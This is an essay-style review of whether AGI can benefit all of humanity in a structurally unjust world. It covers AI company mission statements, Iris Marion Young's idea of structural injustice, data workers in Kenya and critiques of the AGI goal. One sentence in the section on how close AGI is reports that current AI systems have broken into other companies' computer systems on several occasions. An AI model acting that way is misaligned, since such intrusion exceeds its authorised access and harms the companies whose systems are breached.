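# Can artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity in a structurally unjust world?

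## The promise that AGI will benefit everyone, and what structural injustice means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that people can. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has promised since 2015 that its work will benefit humanity as a whole, and its main rivals now make similar promises. These companies are building the technology in a world where a minority already holds most of the wealth, computing power and political influence.

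People disagree about whether AGI can benefit everyone in a structurally unjust world. Some critics expect it to deepen existing injustices, and others would abandon the goal. Optimists think AI will become so cheap that it reaches nearly everyone without anybody having to arrange it. Others argue that every person has a claim to a share of the gains but won't receive it unless institutions deliver it. These groups often argue about different things, partly because "benefit everyone" can mean several things, some easy to achieve and some very hard.

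### What the companies have promised

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a return, and that it aimed to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It also said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), which appeared a day later, has the same phrase but ends it "as is possible safely". The added "safely" matters because a developer who thinks wide release is dangerous can keep the technology to itself and still honour the longer version.

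Two years later, the aim became something like a professional norm through the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 principles that came out of a conference and that some 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed. Under Principle 14, "Shared Benefit", AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible", and under Principle 15, the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly, "to benefit all of humanity". Under Principle 23, people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, only to benefit everyone "rather than one state or organization".

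The wording drew early objections from people who liked the idea. Conn (2018) interviewed several of them in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene thought the principle was meant to settle ownership before anyone knows who will develop the technology first, so that whoever ends up with it has already been told "It's not yours." John Havens, who led an ethics programme at the engineering body IEEE, wanted the principle to add that wealth should make no difference. Otherwise, Havens thought, it could just mean that people benefit from whatever they can afford.

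When people speak of the promise that AGI will benefit everyone, they usually mean OpenAI's 2018 Charter. In it, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and committed to using any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for a trustee's duty to put a beneficiary's interests first.

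The promise also appears in OpenAI's tax returns, where American non-profits must describe their mission every year. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the blogger Willison (2026) compared the versions from 2016 to 2024. The first included an aim to see AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". By 2024 the statement was a single sentence saying that the mission is to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity. Unlike the earlier versions, it includes the word "all", but it doesn't mention even distribution or safety. Gioino (2026) reported worries that dropping the safety language while moving to a for-profit structure would lead the company to favour its investors.

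OpenAI has since put distribution back into its longer statements. In April 2026 its chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* of a future "where everyone can have an excellent life" and added that governments may need to consider "new economic models" to get there. On 8 June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy with widely shared gains, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. It also states, "Everyone should have an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates."

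In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit *materially* from advanced technology, which means actually receiving goods, services or income. They distinguish this from merely having the chance to benefit, and from having a say in how others govern the technology. For example, a farmer who may legally open a free AI account but has no phone signal has an opportunity but no material benefit.

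The other leading developers state their aims more briefly. Google DeepMind says it works "to ensure AI benefits everyone". Anthropic, a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh the public's interest along with the shareholders'), gives its purpose as securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks. Its 2021 incorporation document refers to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). In August 2026 Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* presented a choice between superintelligence "restricted to a few institutions" and a tool that empowers everybody. Meta's answer relies on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported a mixed reception. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed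 that open-source AI matters, but thought that if everyone ended up on Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit.

### What counts as AGI, and how close it is

There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the definition at the head of this section because the systems must outperform people, not just match them, but looser because it doesn't require abilities that nobody pays for. It also matters for the promise that AGI will benefit everyone, because a system that meets OpenAI's definition can do most of the work people now do for a living better than they can.

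In June 2026 OpenAI still described AGI as a future technology. Current systems can already write software and carry out office and research work over many steps without a person directing each one, and companies sell them for that purpose. Several have broken into other companies' computer systems, on at least three occasions according to Chan and Ortutay. Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028 AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. The promise therefore concerns a technology that its makers expect to have within years, and anyone who wants to change how it spreads has about that long.

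### Structural injustice

The idea of structural injustice comes mainly from the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Roughly, structural injustice exists when social processes put some groups at risk of deprivation or domination while widening the opportunities of others. Unlike ordinary wrongdoing, it can occur without anyone having done something wrong.

Young's best-known illustration, from *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), is the story of a tenant called Sandy, which Himmelreich and Lim retell in *AI and Structural Injustice*. Sandy is a single mother who has to move out because a property developer has bought her building. She cannot afford most of the flats near her job, so she settles on one 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car to make the commute bearable. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and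 her children face homelessness.

It is hard to blame any one person for Sandy's situation. The developer bought a building that was for sale. The old landlord may have sold because he could no longer afford the upkeep. The new landlord asked for a customary deposit, and everyone Sandy dealt with may have treated her decently. They all kept to the law and to ordinary morals, yet together their actions left a family without a home. Perhaps Sandy should have asked about the deposit before buying the car, but a more careful tenant on the same wage would still have needed both. Her trouble comes from what housing costs near the jobs, how landlords protect themselves and where the bus routes go. These are part of what Young calls structure, which is "the confluence of institutional rules and interactive routines" (quoted by Himmelreich and Lim), together with the resources people can mobilise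 and physical things like buildings and roads.

Sceptics object that appeals to structure explain nothing because they identify no agent or mechanism. Himmelreich and Lim reply that social scientists give structural explanations all the time. This is true, but the mechanism still has to be spelled out in each case. Jonathan Wolff, writing in *What Is Structural Injustice?* (edited by Browne and McKeown, 2024), raises a different worry, that not every bad outcome of a social process is unjust. On his account, structural injustice requires a social structure, something that keeps it in place, a serious harm or risk of harm to a group, and a separate reason for calling that harm an injustice. The last condition is easy to overlook. If AGI makes some people much richer and leaves others where they were, the result is unequal, but somebody still has to argue that it is unjust.

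Maeve McKeown, one of the volume's editors, thinks theorists have been too quick to leave powerful people out of their accounts, and divides structural injustice into three types. It is *pure* when nobody intended it, nobody could have foreseen it and nobody can fix it. It is *avoidable* when people could foresee the outcome and powerful agents could remedy it but fail to. It is *deliberate* when powerful agents keep it going because they profit from it.

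If the gains from AGI went almost entirely to people who were already rich, the injustice could hardly count as pure, because the developers have foreseen it in print. Altman describes a future in which "a small handful of companies" hold power through superintelligence, and Altman and Pachocki write that broad benefit "will not happen automatically". Whether the injustice would count as avoidable depends on whether anyone is in a position to prevent it. A company that would lose its investors by giving the gains away may not be, while a large government may. An injustice that everyone can foresee and no one can stop fits none of the three types very well. Calling the injustice deliberate would require evidence that those who profit are working to keep things that way. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) has already applied these types to a smaller AI case. It argues that the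 tests used to rank AI models shut out poorer laboratories and communities through habits that each researcher can defend individually, and that this injustice is avoidable.

Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, would disagree with some of this. On Browne's reading of Young, it is close to a defining feature of structural injustice that nobody can trace it to a culprit. A company that knowingly blocks others from the gains is then committing an ordinary, traceable wrong, and the interesting question is how cases move from one category to the other. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what a critic has to prove. Young's version doesn't require bad intentions, so AI companies can't answer it by showing that they acted in good faith.

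### The world the promise has to work in

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite figures from the World Bank and the UN's telecommunications agency. One person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day. More than a billion people lack essential goods and services, and two billion, around a quarter of humanity, have no internet access, which is a problem for a plan to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Wealth is even more unequal. When Conn wrote about the shared-benefit principle in January 2018, the eight richest people owned more than the poorest half of humanity. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh still describe wealth and income as very unequally spread across the world, so that a person's prospects depend heavily on where they are born.

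Figures about who uses AI can obscure how poor the world's poorest people are. OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda of June 2026 that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, and offered this as evidence of broad access. Someone living on $3 a day has about $1,100 a year, so an income line about ninety times higher cannot show whether anyone that poor uses the product.

### Four things "benefit all" could mean

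Suppose two groups of equal size have incomes of 100 and 2 per person, and that these would not have changed without AGI. After AGI, the incomes, adjusted for price changes, might become 1,000 and 3, or 300 and 12, or 1,000 and 1.9.

The weakest reading of the promise is that everyone ends up better off than they would have been without AGI. The first two outcomes meet it, but the third does not, because the poorer group loses 5% of its income. Anyone who simply adds up benefits will still approve of the third outcome, since the loss is small and the total gain is enormous. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that the problem with the shared-benefit principle is that it invites this kind of calculation, which can justify severe harm to a few for a net gain to the many. The phrase "all of humanity", taken literally, rules out that trade, while "as many people as possible" allows it.

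A stronger reading is that everyone gets a substantial share. It is hard to say whether 1,000 and 3 meets this standard. The poorer group's income has risen by half, which for a family near the poverty line can mean regular meals, but the group has received only 1 out of a total gain of 901, or about 0.1 per cent. The increase is substantial compared with the group's previous income but close to nothing compared with the total gain. Altman and Pachocki's phrase "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates" seems to refer to the second comparison, though they give no number. With 300 and 12, the poorer group gets six times its old income and nearly 5 per cent of the gain, which is substantial by the first comparison and at least arguably so by the second.

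Another possible standard is that the worst-off gain most. Of the three outcomes, only 300 and 12 could meet it, and only if gains are measured proportionally. The poorer group's income grows sixfold and the richer group's threefold, but in absolute terms the rich gain 200 and the poor 10. This outcome also leaves the poorer group with the most income. None of the company formulas above commits anyone to putting the worst-off first.

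| Incomes after AGI (before: 100 and 2) | Everyone better off | Everyone gets a substantial share | Worst-off gain most | Nobody under another's domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 3 | Yes | Against past income, yes; as a share of the gain, no | No | Depends on institutions |
| 300 and 12 | Yes | Yes, or arguably | In proportion, yes; in amount, no | Depends on institutions |
| 1,000 and 1.9 | No | No | No | Depends on institutions |

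Slower, more equal growth is not necessarily the better choice. If the richer group in the first outcome gave 9 of its 1,000 to the poorer group, the result would be 991 and 12, as good for the poor as the second outcome and far better for the rich. The gains are so large that even in the third outcome, a transfer of 0.2 would leave everyone better off than when they started. But these figures don't show whether the group with 1,000 would agree to the transfer, or whether anyone could force it to.

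Another reading is that nobody is left under domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere in one's life at will and need not answer for it. Suppose that in the second outcome the poorer group receives its 12 as a monthly payment from the company that owns the AI, and that the company can stop paying anyone it likes, with no court or vote to restrain it. Those people are six times richer than before, but the company dominates them even if it never misses a payment. Now suppose that in the first outcome the group with 3 has secure legal rights and an effective vote over how others use AI on them. This group is freer than the one the company pays, although it is poorer. Incomes are still some evidence of domination, because a gap that widens from 50 to 1 to more than 300 to 1 gives the richer side far more to spend on influence, but either arrangement could exist with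 the same incomes. Young treated domination separately for a similar reason. As Branford and Kraft explain, she used "domination" for the exclusion of groups from decision-making, and "oppression" for the ways in which institutions stunt people's development.

Some of the newest company statements are about power more than income. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, states the company's core belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people should stay in control. The contrast is between people and machines. If a dozen people controlled every powerful AI system, people would still be in control, but nearly everyone would be dominated. Altman's April principles address this problem more directly, with a commitment that key decisions about AI should be settled through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs", but they include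 no procedure for anyone outside the company to hold it to that commitment.

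## The case that AGI will reproduce existing injustice

Many critics of the promise accept that AGI would make the world richer. They object that the new wealth would go to the people who already have most of it. Different authors defend different parts of this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People's positions in the present order determine who holds capital, political voice and compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI.
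2. A general-purpose technology (one that people use across the whole economy, like electricity) takes effect through the order it enters.
3. The people building AGI stand at the top of that order and respond to its incentives.
4. Nothing in AGI itself corrects this.
5. So the gains from AGI will follow existing position unless something intervenes.

### Why gains might follow position

There is plenty of evidence that people's wealth and where they live affect their opportunities and political influence. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* reports that the richest tenth of people own three-quarters of the world's wealth and the poorest half own 2 per cent. Education spending per child, adjusted for prices, is about €220 in sub-Saharan Africa and €9,020 in North America and Oceania. In France and South Korea, the richest tenth of citizens give most of the money for political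 campaigns. Compute is also concentrated. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that more than half of the world's data-centre investment over the next five years will go to the United States.

Before the current AI boom, Toyama (2011) made a well-known case that technology works through the existing order. *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* looked at computer projects in poor communities and argued that technology multiplies what people and institutions can already do, in the direction they already want to go. It doesn't supply ability or good intentions where these are missing. Toyama cites Mark Warschauer's research on schools, in which computers helped well-run schools with strong teachers and did nothing, or some harm, in schools struggling with the basics.

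Toyama gives three reasons why better-off people get more from the same technology. First, they can more easily afford it, and companies design it for them. Second, they have more education and better connections to use it with. Toyama imagines giving an academic and a poor farmer from a remote village the same internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The academic would raise more, despite their equal access. Third, people want different things from technology. After fourteen hours of manual work, most will pick a film over an accounting course.

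A technology that multiplies everyone's income by the same factor widens the absolute gap between rich and poor but leaves the ratio unchanged. If it triples the incomes of two groups that began with 100 and 2, they earn 300 and 6. The gap grows from 98 to 294, but the ratio is still 50 to 1. The ratio widens only if the technology multiplies the richer group's income by more, and Toyama's three reasons explain why it often would.

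Industrialisation supports the claim that AGI will reproduce existing injustice less clearly than critics sometimes suggest. *The Next Great Divergence*, an article from the United Nations Development Programme, compares AI with industrialisation. In 1800 there was "almost no income gap" between regions, and by 1900 people in the industrial powers were far richer and lived far longer than those left behind. This is a good reason to worry about AI. But if regional incomes were so similar in 1800, industrialisation created an income gap more than it reproduced one. Countries differed in other ways, such as military power and access to coal, so industrialisation may still have reproduced inequality in a broader sense. The precedent also suggests that a new technology can greatly change how wealth is distributed between regions.

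Himmelreich and Lim point out that AI research is so expensive that powerful economic actors usually choose which problems it tackles, and that the same actors fund much of the academic work on AI ethics. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) questions whether developers could simply aim AI at "humanity's best interests", since people's interests conflict. A system that raises productivity and financial returns may greatly benefit the richest 0.01 per cent while making life worse for workers and for people who live near mines. A company that wants everyone to benefit may still build first for paying customers.

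### Three conclusions of different strength

The strongest conclusion is that AGI *cannot* benefit everyone in a structurally unjust world. The argument above doesn't establish this, because it ends with "unless something intervenes". A critic who says "cannot" has to show that every intervention would fail, perhaps because those who gain from AGI could always block it. This looks false as a general rule about unjust societies. The World Inequality Lab finds that taxes and transfers cut income gaps by more than 30 per cent in Europe and in North America and Oceania, though societies there are hardly just by Young's standard. Governments might lose this ability if they no longer needed workers, but that would result from full automation, not from structural injustice alone.

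A more cautious conclusion is that AGI will not benefit everyone *by default*. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) takes this position, warning that unmanaged AI could widen the gaps between countries because their starting points are so different. OpenAI's leaders agree with the critics on this point, since Altman and Pachocki also write that broad benefit won't happen automatically. But the default depends on the institutions a country already has. A country with public hospitals and steep taxes on profits will share out some of the gains from AGI even if it passes no new laws. If technology amplifies what is already there, it could amplify these institutions as readily as it amplifies inequality. The default is therefore probably much worse for someone in a country with no working tax office than for a poor person in Denmark.

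Others conclude that AGI will not benefit everyone without specified reforms. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth will take on that aim, at the expense of people and the environment. They want societies to treat AI as a commons, cap the use of natural resources, and favour AI tools over autonomous agents. If AGI replaces most workers, they would add policies such as a wealth tax and a basic income. Naming the reforms makes the claim easier to test, since a single case of widely shared gains without them would refute it. The argument's weak point is the link between redistribution and ending growth. A wealth tax directly affects whether poor people get a share of the gains, but it isn't obvious that their share also depends on rich countries giving up growth.

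All three conclusions also depend on what "benefit" means. The World Inequality Lab reports that since the 1990s the wealth of the very richest, people with at least $100 million or so, has grown by about 8 per cent a year, nearly twice the rate for the poorest half. If those rates were 8 and 4 per cent, the largest fortunes would quadruple in 18 years while the poorest half's wealth doubled. An AGI that only sped up this pattern would reproduce the existing order, yet everyone would still be better off. Critics who object to that outcome are relying on one of the more demanding readings of the promise, such as a substantial share for everyone or freedom from domination. They may well be right to do so, but they should state which reading they are using.

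### What the research on biased AI adds

The most detailed work on AI and structural injustice concerns bias. Himmelreich and Lim begin with an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra outpatient care. Its designers used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for need. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients' needs as lower. Without the bias, the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help would have risen from 17.7% to more than 46%.

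Himmelreich and Lim look for the causes of the lower spending in doctors' unexamined assumptions, the distance between Black neighbourhoods and hospitals, and Black patients' lower trust in medicine. None of these requires anyone to be a racist. They also argue that missing out on one treatment programme may not matter much to a patient who can find help elsewhere, but small disadvantages add up, and many of them fall on the same people.

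Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, follow the process of building a medical AI system and find a way for injustice to get in at every stage:

- *Choosing a problem.* Research money goes disproportionately to the illnesses of the well-off. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, an illness of similar severity that mostly affects Black people.
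- *Collecting data.* Most of the medical data that developers use to train algorithms comes from three American states: California, Massachusetts and New York.
- *Designing and checking the algorithm.* Developers decide which facts about patients to include and which kinds of error to count, and either choice can favour one group.
- *Putting it to use.* A wealthy hospital can have AI assist its doctors, while a poor one may have to rely on AI in place of doctors, however well or badly it performs.

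Because of that last stage, Lin and Chen think an algorithm that works equally well for everyone can still leave an unjust structure in place or reinforce it. They conclude that developers can't fix the problem by adjusting algorithms alone, and that in some areas it may be better not to use AI.

These cases concern much narrower systems than AGI, so it is unclear how far they apply to it. Himmelreich and Lim define AI as statistical methods for making predictions or decisions from data. Lin and Chen limit their account to supervised learning, in which developers train a system on examples that come with the right answers.

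AGI may not repeat the hospital's mistake of using cost to measure need. A system with broad knowledge of medicine and economics could work out that cost is a poor measure, and choose patients in a better way if the hospital asked for that. But some hospitals may want to find expensive patients to cut their bills, and a more capable system would serve that aim better too. AGI would probably also inherit some of the gaps in existing data. Wilson and colleagues examined about 550,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, and found that English accounts for 57 per cent of the volume in text datasets with a language label, although only 18 per cent of people speak it. More capable models may need less data to learn other languages well, which would reduce the effect of this gap.

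Lin and Chen's point about putting AI to use applies best to AGI, because it doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes. Someone would still own a flawless AGI doctor and set its price, and patients would still need a clinic that can carry out the treatment. The bias cases therefore show that ordinary decisions can turn a new technology into a source of injustice, but not how people will share the gains from a technology far more valuable than a hospital algorithm.

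### The Invisibility Hypothesis

In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) worry about AGI's effect on the Global South, meaning countries in a disadvantaged position in the world economy, mostly in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. They argue that the problem will start well before AI can do everyone's job, because lenders, insurers and large buyers that hand their decisions to AI will favour people whom automated systems can easily assess.

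The paper calls people *machine-legible* if they have a stable identity, transactions that leave a standard record, and work whose quality a system can measure and compare. People are *economically invisible* when automated systems can't reliably check these things. Street traders, small farmers and others in the informal economy are often invisible, however good they are at their work.

Suppose a woman called Atieno sells dried fish in a market town, mostly for cash. She makes a steady profit and always pays her supplier on time, but only the supplier and her neighbours know it. She asks a bank for a loan to buy a freezer. The bank used to send an officer to look at an applicant's stall, but it now uses a system that scores people on their recorded sales, and she has almost none. The system has no evidence that she is a bad risk, but it can't distinguish her from someone who is, and the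 bank finds it cheaper to turn her down than to investigate.

Without a freezer, Atieno can't supply the local school, whose purchasing system also requires invoices and proof of cold storage. An insurer turns her down because it can't verify her stock. Then a flood ruins a week's worth of fish, and she starts again with less to sell. The man at the next stall, who is no better at business, happened to take payments by phone and got the loan. A year later he has twelve recorded repayments, a school contract and an insurance history, while Atieno has three refusals. The next lender to compare them has good statistical reasons to prefer him.

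Lechuga López and Lara describe this loop, in which exclusion leaves people with fewer records, and having fewer records leads to more exclusion. Nobody has automated Atieno's job, and her customers still want to buy fish. Every institution she dealt with acted sensibly by its own standards, much as the landlords did in Young's story of Sandy.

The loop makes Atieno worse off than she is today only if automated systems replace arrangements that currently work for her. The bank in this example used to send an officer, but many banks have never lent to market traders, and those traders lose nothing when the banks automate. If Atieno's supplier keeps selling to her on trust, she may fall behind the man at the next stall without losing any income. The hypothesis is most worrying where the informal arrangements disappear too, for example if a large company buys out the supplier and uses its own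 software to decide who gets credit.

Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. In what they call the utopia, people get the same expert advice, health care and education wherever they live, and AI helps governments become less corrupt. In the collapse, the economy no longer needs most people. Wealth and power gather in a few regions, or even among a few individuals, and the rest of the world matters mainly for its land and natural resources. They think a middle ground is most likely, in which present inequalities deepen. People with advantages gain a great deal, while informal workers gradually lose access to the systems that provide credit, insurance and contracts. They expect this path to be hard to change because there is never a clear break.

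Lechuga López and Lara describe the change as a move from exploitation to exclusion. Colonial rule was brutal, but it depended on people's labour, and an economy run by AGI might not. People whose labour was no longer needed would lose power as well as income, because they could no longer put pressure on anyone by striking or working slowly. Lechuga López and Lara expect elites in the Global South to stay connected to the global economy, while those at the bottom of the same societies drop out of it.

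The argument is conceptual and offers no new data. The paper's only figures are maps of income, corruption and population, which show that the Global South is poorer and has weaker institutions but not that automated decisions exclude anyone. An obvious test would be to compare how often lenders approved equally reliable informal traders before and after automating. The argument also relies on two different mechanisms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Atieno is excluded because of missing records, which could happen with today's software, whereas the collapse happens because nobody needs human labour.

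### The people and materials AI depends on now

AI companies still rely on a great many data workers in the Global South. These workers label images and text and rate AI models' answers. Some, called *content moderators*, screen violent or sexual material, and their decisions also become training data. Most data workers are employed by contractors or find tasks through online platforms.

In December 2025, Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. Two-thirds of the workers saw graphic material at work, 60 of them every day, and those who saw more of it earned no more than the others. Seventy-nine said they had worked directly for a large technology company, and 51 named OpenAI.

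For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues worked with a union of African content moderators and heard from 81 people, nearly all of them current or former moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 42 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a national average of $590 according to the study. Most of those who reported their hours worked more than eight a day. Seven of 63 had no contract, and another 15 had contracts of less than three months. When asked about problems at work, 54 of 63 mentioned severe emotional stress and 52 said they were afraid of reprisals if they spoke up.

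These surveys probably overstate how bad the average job is. Both teams found respondents through workers' organisations, which attract people with grievances, and 67 of the 81 respondents in the union survey were out of work at the time. The surveys also aren't fully independent, because Mophat Okinyi, a former data labeller and union organiser, is an author of both. Pidoux and colleagues, who call their survey exploratory, found that several people listed both a contractor and the company it served, so some of the Kenyans who reported working "directly" for OpenAI or Meta may have meant work through a contractor. Even so, respondents in both surveys reported low pay and distressing work, and looking at violent images every day harms the people who do it even if their jobs aren't typical.

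Many people do this work alone, outside Africa's contracting firms. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes workers who register as independent providers on platforms such as Appen and Microworkers and do small tasks, often from home. They are even less likely than a contractor's employees to find a manager to complain to.

These low-paid workers may be better off than they would have been without AI, even though they receive a tiny share of what their work is worth to its final users and have almost no say in how they do it. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that data work brings income to places with few formal jobs, and some of the workers would otherwise have had no wage. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that conditions at contractors can improve when the client companies demand it. If so, the injustice is *avoidable* in McKeown's sense, because a powerful company could correct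 much of it but hasn't.

Mining is harder to connect to AI than moderation is. O'Neill and colleagues describe an ecologically unequal exchange between poor and rich regions, which includes the extraction of materials for computer hardware, data centres' use of water and power, and electronic waste. Computer hardware contains tantalum, for example, much of which comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbours, where many miners dig by hand. But phones and cars use the same metals, and the ore passes through several traders and smelters on the way to manufacturers. It is therefore difficult to link a miner's pay to AI, or to say how much of the harm from mining would disappear without AI.

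Data work may offer an early test of whether workers will go from being exploited to being irrelevant. Wilson and colleagues report that about 40 per cent of the training data for Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, was synthetic, meaning other AI models had generated it. If this use of synthetic data continues, companies could eventually stop needing the people they now underpay. So far the evidence is mixed, because developers are also commissioning new data from people. For the Ego4D dataset, 923 participants recorded 3,670 hours of first-person video for researchers to train AI on.

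### Could AGI change the order it enters?

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that nothing in AGI itself corrects existing injustice. Toyama's case for this claim assumes that technology is a tool and that a tool can't replace missing human ability. That was a reasonable assumption about computers in 2011, but AGI by definition supplies the missing ability.

If the academic and the farmer each had an AGI, the farmer would have help writing in any language, finding donors and planning a campaign. Much of the academic's advantage in education would disappear. The academic would still know richer people, though, and donors who suddenly receive thousands of excellent letters may give to whoever they already trust. Of Toyama's three reasons why the better-off gain more, AGI would most weaken the one about skill. It would do less about cost, connections, or officials who don't want to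 help. Lechuga López and Lara similarly argue that an AI system might design an excellent farming policy that no ministry can carry out.

There is already a small example of AI correcting an injustice. Poorer and non-white patients with arthritis of the knee report more pain than doctors' readings of their X-rays can explain. Lin and Chen describe how Emma Pierson and colleagues trained an AI system on X-rays from a varied group of patients to predict the pain that patients reported, rather than the doctors' gradings. The system accounted for much more of the difference in pain than the standard method did. The causes were visible in the X-rays, but doctors missed them because they were following decades-old guidelines based mostly on white British patients.

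The example counts against the idea that AI can only copy the biases of its surroundings. But the result depended largely on the researchers, who suspected that the guidelines were biased and deliberately chose different data. A more capable system might suggest such a study unprompted, but somebody would still have to act on the results. Better readings also help only patients who can get treatment.

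AGI could also weaken the invisibility loop, because it might not need the standardised records that Lechuga López and Lara assume automated systems will require. It could make sense of the untidy evidence Atieno does have, such as photographs of her stall, voice messages from her supplier and a notebook of debts. An assistant on her phone could turn this evidence into proper accounts and fill in the school's forms. The bank could then do what its loan officer once did at very little cost.

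Much would depend on whether lenders believed the records, since AI that makes it easy to produce a year of honest accounts also makes it easy to fake them. Banks might respond by accepting only evidence that is hard to fake, such as payments through a verified account, which would again favour the man at the next stall. Sharing detailed records with lenders also carries risks. A lender that can see every sale Atieno makes can work out the highest interest rate she could bear, and keep most of what she gains from the freezer.

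Himmelreich and Lim leave open whether AI should count as part of the structure of society, like the tax system and the courts. If it should, AGI would itself help determine who has which opportunities, so it is misleading to picture it as entering a fixed order. It could reduce injustice if cheap expert help weakened the professions and schools that now pass on advantage, or deepen it if a few companies came to control the systems everyone depends on for credit, work and medical care.

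The claim that nothing in AGI guarantees a correction of injustice is more defensible than the claim that nothing in AGI corrects it, which is too strong. The weaker claim is enough to reject the idea that everyone will benefit whatever institutions do, but it doesn't show that they won't benefit by default. To show that, critics need evidence that the forces favouring the well-off will outweigh the benefits of cheap expertise. Field trials with poor users are more likely to provide it than a theory of social structure.

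## The case for giving up AGI as a goal

Other critics object to building AGI in the first place. They have four main arguments: nobody could test such a system for safety, the goal grew out of ideologies with roots in eugenics, a small and powerful group chose it for everyone else, and talk of AGI draws attention and money away from better uses. Critics often combine these arguments, but each could be wrong without undermining the others. If an argument would no longer hold once everyone received a fair share of AGI's gains, it is about distribution, and better institutions might address it.

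### Testing a system with no defined use

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres, is probably the best-known attack on the goal of building AGI. Its engineering argument starts from how people test ordinary products. Suppose a company builds a program to find tumours in chest X-rays. Testers know what images it will receive and what the correct answers are, so they can count how often it is wrong, and for which patients. Nobody can specify the inputs and correct outputs in this way for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres conclude that no appropriate test could establish what people should and shouldn't use it for. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, which has the same title, they think the race to AGI has already produced models that are "unscoped and thus unsafe".

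Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, add that developers use a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They call this *generality debt*, because the postponed work gets harder. Broad tests of ability don't replace this work, since most are bundles of separate tasks that may not resemble what users need.

One answer is to limit how a system is used instead of what it can do. A newly qualified doctor could do many jobs, but the licence covers only medicine. A regulator could likewise approve a general model for reading X-rays and forbid its use for sentencing prisoners. This works as long as somebody controls what the model does, but much less well when millions of people use it for whatever comes to mind or when it acts alone for hours, because a good score on X-rays is weak evidence of what it will do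 with the hospital's email. A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee safety either, since the hospital algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs had a single defined job.

Sharing the gains fairly would not answer this argument, because it would not make an untested system safer. If everyone received the system, its failures would affect everyone too. But the argument is a stronger objection to releasing AGI without limits than to ever trying to build it.

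### Where the goal came from

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people and eventually go beyond the human species. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists build on that hope and variously look forward to superhuman machines and the settlement of space. Rationalists try to improve human reasoning, effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

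Gebru and Torres argue that these movements are one family, descended from eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and some of them developed transhumanism. Modern transhumanists and their allies helped to found, fund and popularise the effort to build AGI. In Truthdig's public discussion *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled that the connection was direct, though she had expected a subtle one. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, was also a leading cosmist and, by Gebru's account, wanted to create post-humans.

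Gebru and Torres also see old prejudices in the movement today. They point to its preoccupation with IQ and to its members' approving references to Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres consider a racist. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, but they think the ideologies still drive the race to build it, and that this race produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies this criticism to the promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity, arguing that the "humanity" in these utopias doesn't include Black and marginalised people.

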